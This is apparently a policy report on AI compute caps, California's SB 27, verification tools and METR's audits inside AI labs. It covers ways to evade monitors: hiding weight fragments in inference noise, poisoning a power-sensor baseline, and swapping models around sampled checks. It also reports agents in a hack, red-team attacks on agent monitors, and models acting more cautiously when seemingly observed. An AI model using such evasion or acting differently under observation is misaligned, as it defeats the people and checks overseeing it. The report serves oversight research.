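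The estimate is based on a tighter cap than the 20% in their example, and a start date that now leaves companies only a few weeks to begin voluntarily. In an earlier calculation, Lifland and colleagues used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, with the median views of two of its forecasters, and started the restrictions once AI could fully automate software engineering. They assumed that companies would devote 70% of their compute to customers, 25% to safety research and 5% to capabilities, and that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Changing any of these assumptions could change the estimated delay considerably.

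Lifland and colleagues support a constant cap, but they expect it to delay progress mostly while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather have the extra time later, when the risk is higher and more capable AI could help with safety research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, they suggested a nine-month waiting period instead, during which a company may not use a new model for its own AI research. Their model projects that progress would be faster under the waiting period than under the cap at first, but slower once AI is highly capable.

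In their forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the cap similar to or slightly better than a waiting period overall, and would ideally combine the two. A waiting period would still require auditing. Lifland points out that auditors would have to separate internal from external use of a model and account for all the company's compute.

### California's SB 27

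A California bill, SB 27, combines both measures. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with sponsorship from Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, describe its terms in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*.

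The cap would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From 1 April 2027, these developers could use only a certain percentage of their compute for frontier research. They would also have to wait after last changing a model's weights before using the model to automate research or using its output to improve their training methods. During the wait, they could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

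Developers would publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and their division of compute, along with staff surveys that cover how much AI speeds up their work. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

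Auditing would begin much later than the cap. The bill requires independent verification of the reports only from 1 October 2028, so for the 18 months before that, a company's own figures would be the main evidence. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no power to audit companies itself during this time.

Only the attorney general could enforce the rules, through court orders and fines. The maximum fine for each violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too. If extra research were worth a net $2 million a day to a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a fine of $1 million a day would not deter the company even if discovery were certain. If the percentage were 0.1%, the fine would be $50 million a day, which would deter the company as long as it expected at least a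 4% chance of paying. The missing percentage therefore matters more than the dollar figure, but with no auditor for 18 months, the chance of paying might not reach 4%.

Lifland and colleagues are most concerned about the exemption for models below 10²⁵ operations. As algorithms improve, new models below this size could become better than the older, larger ones a company is allowed to use, and the company could do its research with them instead. A company might also arrange its spending so that less than $1 billion goes to the larger models.

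The bill's measure of compute creates another loophole, because it counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company might have equal numbers of two types of chip and do all of its research on 60% of the older chips. If its method counts one new chip as two old ones, research takes 20% of its total compute. Counting a new chip as three old ones lowers the share to 15% for the same work. A fixed table of conversion rates would remove this choice, though someone would have to update it for each new chip.

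SB 27 is still a proposal. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Congress could override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan federal draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

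In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill and lists supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which it would restrict, but adds that one OpenAI employee has mixed feelings because of the cap on a share of compute. One problem with such a cap is that it rises with the company's total compute. A company that used 660,000 of its million chips for capabilities research would have to cut back to 150,000 under a 15% cap, but could return to 660,000 if it grew to 4.4 million chips. A regulator that wants a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

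### Disputes over what counts as research

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found no standard method for deciding which activities to count toward a project's total compute. The only openly available guidelines it identified came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies. The paper recommends counting all the compute a project used. Disclosing what the compute was for is harder, because the same work can serve more than one purpose. For example, training a model to notice its own programming mistakes makes it both safer to use and better at programming.

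Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition, but they argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside the cap cannot advance capabilities much. The earlier assumption by Lifland and colleagues was that safety research advances capabilities about a fifth as much as the same amount of capabilities research. If the same ratio applies to the 11% for other research in the example, that work would add about two points to the 20%. This is tolerable, but a company could choose projects that advance capabilities much more.

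Counting every mixed project towards the cap prevents some of this, but safety research with a useful by-product then has to compete for compute with the work the company most wants to do. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring companies to publish their safety research instead. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors, so auditors would mainly have to check that it had published the work. But companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to real products. The proposal would therefore start by requiring companies to use about 5% of their compute for safety, exempt some code from publication, and raise the requirement to 25% only if the arrangement worked.

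Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues more broadly that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI means, and that favouring the idea is much easier than defending one of its "many flawed mechanisms". But Leicht wants people to develop mechanisms now, since policymakers may otherwise rush to adopt a bad one.

### Company logs and trade secrets

An auditor who only reads the company's log can catch inconsistent entries but not a cluster that the log leaves out. Lifland therefore wants auditors to verify how much compute the company has as well as how it is allocated. They could compare the logged hours with chip purchases, rental contracts and electricity bills, much as in compute accounting between states. The 60,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would probably leave traces in such records, but mislabelled research on known chips would not.

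Cankaya's objection to relying on totals applies only partly here, because auditors would see a record of each workload behind the totals. But the company writes that record, whereas *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which deals with rival states, calls for evidence that a party cannot alter afterwards. Lifland and colleagues think embedded auditors backed by government enforcement should be enough for domestic rules, since a company has fewer ways than a state to interfere with hardware and supply chains. Whether they are enough depends on the auditors having real access from the start, which SB 27 does not provide.

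Real access would let auditors see sensitive material, because the log would contain unreleased code, descriptions of training data and customers' conversations. The public would see only totals and short descriptions of sampled projects. Network taps could also expose customers' private data. Lifland and colleagues suggest using AI systems for some of the auditing, because a company can shut them down and erase their memory afterwards. Someone other than the company would still need to test an AI auditor. Otherwise the company could supply one that overlooks its breaches.

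### Work outside the cap

A company under a cap could let others do the research. Lifland and colleagues warn that under SB 27, start-ups could use a large developer's models for AI research without waiting and without adding to the developer's total. The developer could then get the results through a purchase or a partnership. In August they proposed that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from their customers. Auditors could look for such data in training records, but an idea that a new employee brings would be much harder to trace.

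A domestic cap also would not apply to foreign developers. Lifland and colleagues reply that the United States has time to spare, estimating that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. A cap would only slow development, so the lead might last longer. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could lift the cap, and regular reports on compute and capabilities would help the government decide when to lift it.

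## Laboratory tests: what technical checks cost to run

Treaty monitoring and company audits would be cheaper if machines could do most of the checking without exposing the model. Researchers have measured the overhead of several such checks, usually on a single chip. The strongest check is a cryptographic proof, which until late 2026 was far too slow for a large model.

### Proving which model gave an answer

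Someone who sends a question to an AI service cannot tell which model answered it. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a service that routes requests could secretly use a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the answer before it reaches the user. A regulator that has approved one model for release likewise cannot tell whether a given answer came from that model. Provable inference solves this problem with a cryptographic proof that a given answer came from a given model, without revealing the model.

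In Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights. After answering a request, the provider runs the calculation through a prover, a program that produces a proof that the committed weights lead to that answer. The prover encodes the intermediate results so that one false step would corrupt much of the encoded data, which means a checker needs to look at only a few places. A hash of the provider's own data determines those places, so the provider can't choose them. Random masking keeps the disclosed values from revealing the weights.

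Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters whose weights Meta has published. Only about 17 billion of them are active for any one token, and the work of proving depends on that smaller number. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, give the main measurements:

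- The prover ran on one Nvidia H100 chip with 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of ordinary memory.
- The commitment took about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- A batch of 24 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, took about 221 seconds, or 111 tokens a second.
- Each proof was about 19 MB. A checker without an AI chip needed 17 seconds to verify it on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

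Proving used about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much when Anthropic compared it with the heaviest load tested. This is a large improvement on earlier systems. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites one that took 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

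### Limits of the prototype

The limit of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, covers the question and the answer together. That is enough for a short conversation but not for an AI agent that reads a large collection of code. A rival company, Attestable, announced a system in August 2026 that handles 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable calls its measurements alpha results, and its system requires the model to do its main calculations in whole numbers.

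The speed of 111 tokens a second depends on batching. For a single request, FlashProve reaches only 17 tokens a second, so a customer who wants a proof straight away waits about a minute, and the proof uses at least 460 times the chip time of the answer itself. A regulator that checks answers days later can wait for a full batch.

The comparison with ordinary running is also imperfect. The prover used a compressed version of Maverick that stores most weights in 4 bits, while the baseline was an 8-bit version on eight H100s. A proof holds only for the exact weights in the commitment, so a provider that serves the 8-bit version would have to switch to the compressed one or commit to its own, at an unknown cost. The ratio counts only AI chips, leaving out the processor cores and memory. It would also be lower for a less efficient provider. If a provider got half as much out of each chip as the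 baseline did, proving would cost 36 to 47 times as much as its ordinary running.

The software may contain errors too. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol accepts only true statements. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run all match. The published verifiers agreed on every test proof, but they could still contain an exploitable flaw.

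### Proving only a sample

A provider does not need to prove every answer. If a proof takes k times as much chip time as the answer, proving a share r of all answers raises the cost of running the model by a fraction r × k. With k between 72 and 94, proving 1% of answers adds 72–94%, and proving 0.1% adds 7–9%.

A provider that gives n answers from the wrong model escapes only if the sample misses all of them. The chance of catching at least one is

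1 − (1 − r)^n.

With r = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the chance of missing all of them is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the regulator has about a 95% chance of catching the provider.

| Share of answers proved | Added computing cost | Chance of catching 300 swapped answers | Chance of catching 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72–94% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 7–9% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.7–0.9% | 3% | 26% |

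The result depends on the number of swapped answers, not on their share of the traffic. A service that gives a million answers a day and swaps 1% of them reaches 3,000 swapped answers in a little over seven hours. If each swap saves the provider one cent, Becker's condition implies that, at a sampling rate of 0.1%, a fine of just over $10 per swapped answer found is enough to deter swapping. Sampling is therefore a cheap way to stop a provider from saving money with a worse model, but it would catch a single dangerous use of an unapproved model only one time in a thousand.

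The checks require little hardware. Anthropic's ratio implies that about 1.5 H100s could serve the million daily answers if they all reach the 1,024-token limit. Proving 1% of the answers would take about 1.1 more H100s, and proving 0.1% would take about 0.1 more. At 1%, the regulator would receive 188 GB of proofs a day and could verify them on three processor cores.

These figures assume that the regulator picks the sample at random after the provider has given the answers. A provider that knew the sample in advance could use the approved model only for those answers. The regulator also has to treat a missing proof as a failed check, and it needs a complete list of answers from someone other than the provider, because the provider could leave out the swapped answers.

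### Re-running a sample

Sampled recomputation costs less. The checker re-runs a random part of the reported work and compares the results, but honest results can differ too. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions affects the result, and that order can change with the load on the server. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through the same large model, produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the token it calculated to be most likely.

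The Token-DiFR method removes most of the remaining randomness by giving the provider and the checker the same random seed. The checker runs the answer through its own copy of the model, finds the token that copy would have chosen at each position, and scores how far the provider's choice falls short. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. If the provider secretly uses a 4-bit version to save money, the checker needs only 300 tokens to distinguish its output from honest output almost perfectly.

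The provider does no extra work. The checker can process a finished answer three to five times faster than the provider generated it, so re-running 1% of answers takes computing power equal to about 0.2–0.3% of the provider's. Proving the same answers with FlashProve would take more than 200 times as much.

To make this saving, the checker needs the model's weights. This is no obstacle when the weights are published, and Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on outside companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. The developer of a secret model would have to hand over the weights, its most valuable asset, or let the checker work inside the company. The method can also miss small changes. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was poor at detecting slightly more random word choice when the provider and the checker used different types of chip.

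A variant compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and detects the 4-bit version from two tokens. But a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and send the matching fingerprints. *VeriLLM* (2025) combines checks that take little computation with checks that take a lot. The provider commits to its intermediate results before anyone knows which positions the checker will re-run, and the parties can use a cryptographic proof if they disagree.

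Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used recomputation as a defence against a thief who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. On models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, they measured how much the thief could hide in the small variations that honest computing produces. For the largest model, this was less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. They estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

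That is useful against theft, but probably too weak for a treaty that allows inference and prohibits training. A cheat could use the same hidden channel to pass training updates between groups of chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* puts the acceptable limit at 0.01% if recomputation is the main safeguard, up to 50 times stricter than the measured bound. The alternatives it lists are accounting for more than 95% of all computation or wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. According to the paper, no known prototype met any of these targets.

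Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a checker can run after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In trials on four models, some attackers who knew the random seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token remained undetected after 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token and 500 tokens per response, they could have sent about 3,750 bits, which is enough for several cryptographic keys but far less than a set of model weights.

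### A test with secret questions and a secret model

Outside evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them and train on them. Giving evaluators the model's weights would prevent this, but developers refuse. In August 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, reported using confidential computing, also called protected execution, to protect the questions without handing over the weights. They used it with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models.

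*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the procedure. Google and AVERI both approve the code in advance. Google then sends encrypted weights, and AVERI sends encrypted questions, to an enclave, a protected area of a machine that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The hardware produces a signed record of the code that is running, called attestation. Only AVERI can decrypt and grade the answers. Each side may hide parts of its code from the other, but the hidden parts can call only approved functions without network access.

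AVERI used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The 2024 trial by AISI and Anthropic, by contrast, used the long-outdated GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

Protected execution slowed the H100 chip by less than 5% in Nvidia's measurements, which were separate from the trial. Legal agreements and code review made up most of the trial's expense, but no total for them has been published. Later trials of this type will probably cost less than this first one, because the parties can reuse contracts and approved code.

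The trial did not fully meet its design. Rewriting Google's software to use only open components was too much work, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could not inspect. Google also operates the services that sign the attestation, and outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published version. AVERI therefore had to trust Google on points where a dishonest company might cheat. The model also fitted on one chip, whereas the largest models need many. The method's developers next aim to support encrypted groups of chips.

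An enclave also cannot show that customers receive the model the evaluator tested. Provable inference could show this if the developer published a commitment to the tested weights and later proved that a sample of its public answers came from them. Anthropic has looked at protected execution for another purpose, securing its own models and its users' data, but described that work as an early sketch.

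### Taps on the network and sensors on the power supply

Network taps have the least cost data. In Cankaya's design, having auditors re-run one training record in 1,000 would add about 0.1% to the computing bill, because training has no shortcut like the one for checking finished answers, so each re-run takes about as much computing as the original. The taps, storage and secure site would cost extra, but the pilots so far are too small to show how much.

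The data on power sensors are better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around the supply cable to record the current flowing into an AI chip during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, and used it to flag anything that looked different, so inspectors do not need examples of every way to cheat.

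The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training, a continuous monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. The data are compatible with anything from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. At the observed rate, 30,000 chips would produce about 82,000 false alarms a day, far too many to investigate. But a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together, while false alarms would average about 57 a minute if they were independent. Inspectors could therefore limit their responses to times when several hundred sensors react within the same minute. This approach would fail if a software update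 changed the current on every chip at once.

Kimpson also found that an operator can defeat the monitor by secretly training a model while the permitted work is being recorded. The monitor can then learn to treat training as normal and miss it later. Leaving permitted work out of the recording is an obvious mistake because it causes false alarms. When the recording did not include idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, and probably repeat it whenever the permitted work changed.

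| Method | Computing overhead | What it establishes | What the checker has to trust | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable inference | 72–94 times per proved answer, or 7–9% in total if the provider proves 0.1% | The answer came from the committed weights | The verification software and the list of answers | 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens |
| Sampled recomputation | About 0.2–0.3% for the checker if it re-runs 1% | The answer fits the declared model, within normal variation | Its own copy of the model, the logs and the secrecy of the sample | 30 billion parameters |
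| Protected execution | Under 5%, by Nvidia's measurements | Approved code ran on the supplied model and questions | The chip makers and the cloud company | A small commercial Gemini model on one chip |
| Network taps | No figure for a full system | Which data entered and left | The taps and the secure environment | One rack of chips |
| Power sensors | None on the chip itself | The current looks like permitted work | The sensor and the original recording | One type of chip, 23.4 hours |

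### What a determined state could do

Most of these tests assume that something a government could attack is secure. Rinberg and colleagues assume a record of all traffic that nobody can alter unnoticed, an honest verification server, and no way to send data out except through the model's answers. A state that owns the building could add a second cable or bribe the person who maintains the log. It could also power the chips from a supply that has no sensor, open a chip to extract the keys that protect an enclave, or use disguises other than Kimpson's five.

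Treaty designs have to assume more capable adversaries. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes that both sides are states with the best hacking abilities in the world. It also requires that the monitoring equipment not make the site easier to break into, which none of the measurements above tests.

Provable inference should hold up best, because its mathematics does not depend on who owns the chips. A state could not prove a false answer without breaking the cryptography or finding a flaw in the software. But it could still train a forbidden model on undeclared chips, so proofs and recomputation both need compute accounting too, as Lui notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026). FlashProve also produces no proofs about training, although *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) mentions research groups trying to extend such proofs to the amount of compute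 used in training.

How much overhead is acceptable depends on the alternative. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that none of these tools is ready and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let them reopen. At the higher overhead estimate, a provider that had to prove 1% of its answers would keep only about 52% of its capacity for customers, while one that had to prove 0.1% would keep about 91%. Even keeping 52% is a large gain over an idle data centre, though it is a heavy burden compared with running unmonitored.

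## Field experience: outside evaluators inside AI companies

Sensors and cryptographic proofs can show what a chip did, but not whether a company's safety argument is sound or how much AI is speeding up its research. Outsiders have to read internal documents, test unreleased models and question staff to judge those things. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face hack, did this at several companies in 2026. All had agreed to let it in, so these cases are weak evidence about a company trying to hide a breach.

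### A pilot with four companies

In late 2025, METR (2025) planned to assess whole developers instead of individual models, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. A pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI examined whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them, and led to a first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to METR, the companies let it test internal models, read their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review non-public evidence about how they control agents.

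METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. Combining the companies' results in the public report may make them more willing to take part, but a regulator would need the private reports to act against any one company.

METR also needed a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to advise it on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. An evaluator without a legal right of access has to pay for this work before testing anything. Contracts were also a large part of the cost when AVERI tested Google's model in an enclave.

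### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face hack on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team planned to stay for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited it back twice in August. The return visits made the report more reliable. On the second visit, the team clarified how OpenAI had put the data together. On the third, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of records because METR's draft had pointed out gaps.

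OpenAI chose the period that METR investigated. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes, and METR did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication. METR could therefore describe what the records showed but could not assess whether OpenAI had responded well. According to The Decoder, METR believes that independent researchers should ideally investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the investigations.

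METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for running OpenAI's models. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year with overheads, or about $2,200 per working day, the labour of all three investigators would have cost only about $130,000, even if they had worked full time from the first visit until publication four weeks later. The credits cost more because the team had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, and gave much of that work to AI agents. An inquiry with 40 days on the premises would use about $2.7 million in credits at the same daily rate, and considerably more if several models checked each transcript.

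METR calls these AI agents "often-unreliable". Stan adds that the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the hack. An evaluator that searches for misbehaviour with the company's own model may miss the same things that model misses. Using a competitor's model would reduce this risk, but the company would have to allow its confidential records onto the competitor's servers or find a way to run the competitor's model on its own servers.

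OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted much longer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic again supplied free tokens but did not pay for the work. At the labour cost assumed above, the evaluators' time was worth about $300,000, which is at the bottom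 of Brundage and colleagues' range for an audit of a few weeks. This estimate excludes the tokens and Anthropic's staff time.

METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the team concluded that on well-specified tasks the rate was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. One index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable ways of analysing it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law required action once the rate of progress had doubled, METR could not have determined from this assessment whether Anthropic had reached that threshold, even after 11 weeks inside the company.

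The access still revealed things that outsiders could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

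METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out of the same visit. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. This kind of disagreement matters to a regulator because a threshold is useful only if the company admits to crossing it.

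Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had reached no conclusion on the subject, so the decision did not suppress a finding. But the proposed compute caps depend on this figure, and even a company that had invited evaluators in could decide not to have it checked. The proposals for verified compute reports therefore still lack a full trial inside a frontier developer.

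### What each level of access can establish

The table arranges METR's work by the kind of access it had.

| Access | Example | What an evaluator can conclude | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Tests of a released model | How the model performs on those tests | Unreleased models and internal safeguards |
| Early access to a model | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | Whether a model has dangerous abilities before its release | How the company uses the model itself |
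| Internal documents | Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion | Evidence the company left out |
| Internal models and their reasoning | The four-company pilot | What the most advanced agents can do and how the company controls them | Anything outside the evidence supplied |
| Site visit on a fixed question | The OpenAI inquiry | What happened in a particular incident | Matters outside the agreed scope |
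| Staff-level access | The Anthropic assessment | How research is changing, and whether public and internal statements match | Whatever the company declines to share |

A document review can show that a company's argument is weak without showing whether its conclusion is true. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Some of it came from a small staff survey with loosely framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests of the model.

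Staff-level access does not automatically include the lower levels of access. At Anthropic, METR worked from records and interviews, and it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. In the earlier pilot, it had tested internal models itself. A regulator that asks for "deep access" should therefore specify which models, records and people the evaluator can reach.

Short visits can be enough to answer a narrow question. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in which evaluators tried to defeat the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and a pair from METR and Redwood Research did it at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI reports that it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. A regulator would need a return visit to learn whether the exercise had made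 the systems safer.

Outside evaluators may need access to staff more than access to files. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and primarily needs to talk to staff. Staff can point an evaluator to the few documents that matter, but they can also mislead.

Giving evaluators full access to a model does not guarantee that they will see its normal behaviour. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models were somewhat more cautious and reasoned for longer when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with a company account could see better behaviour than customers do. Testing under several identities would help to reveal the difference.

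### Redaction

An evaluator with deep access has more to report, including more that the company may want to remove. The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR saw far more for the assessment published two weeks later, but Anthropic redacted most of its key evidence, as noted earlier.

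METR could say where a redaction mattered, but it could not publish important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is a serious gap because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the evaluators did not all agree on the main estimate. Another expert might have estimated 1.5 from the same evidence, and readers cannot check whether that is so.

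According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to move faster. The concern is reasonable, since an audit meant to support a slowdown would undermine itself if it helped competitors speed up. But the details are also commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic was protecting the public and how far its own lead.

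Three weeks before METR published the assessment, Anthropic had announced terms that narrowed its right to redact. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified. The November assessment had begun two months before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. A future report will show whether the new categories allow METR to publish more evidence, which they may not if Anthropic interprets "model architectures"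 broadly.

Chiodo argues that a company that reserves any such right from the start has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects companies to redact for political and commercial reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The November assessment is consistent with that promise, since Anthropic left in METR's criticism of the redactions. But a company can leave in an unfavourable finding and redact the evidence for it, which makes the finding easy to dismiss.

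A second reviewer could reduce reliance on one group's judgement. For an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. Another evaluator or a government body could do the same for METR's reports. This would add another possible source of leaks and, if the review took as long as METR's work at Anthropic, about $300,000 in labour. A review limited to the redacted evidence should cost much less.

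### How independent the evaluators are

Some White House officials and AI executives regard existing evaluators as too close to the leading AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Critics have also objected to evaluators' links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Unlike the others, this complaint suggests a bias towards finding danger rather than towards pleasing companies.

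METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small and people who have worked at frontier developers are well placed to evaluate models. That is true, but it also means many evaluators have former colleagues at the companies they assess, or might work there in the future. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

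METR's policy is to try to remove conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Donations fund it, although AI companies provide free access and tokens. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. The credits for the OpenAI inquiry equal less than 1% of that, so losing them would not threaten METR's survival.

Losing access would do more damage, because METR cannot buy it elsewhere. Anthropic could decline individual requests during its assessment, and METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. In the OpenAI report, METR disclosed that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers cannot tell what a less cautious version would have contained.

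In the earlier inspection model, an auditor who kept quiet about one breach in ten hardly changed the inspection rate needed for deterrence, so occasionally softening a minor finding does little harm. Withholding a finding that would stop a major release would do much more. METR has publicly criticised a company's evidence, wording and redactions, which is real evidence of independence. But in both reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low, so neither review tested whether METR would publish a finding that could cost a company billions of dollars, or whether the company would give METR access again afterwards.

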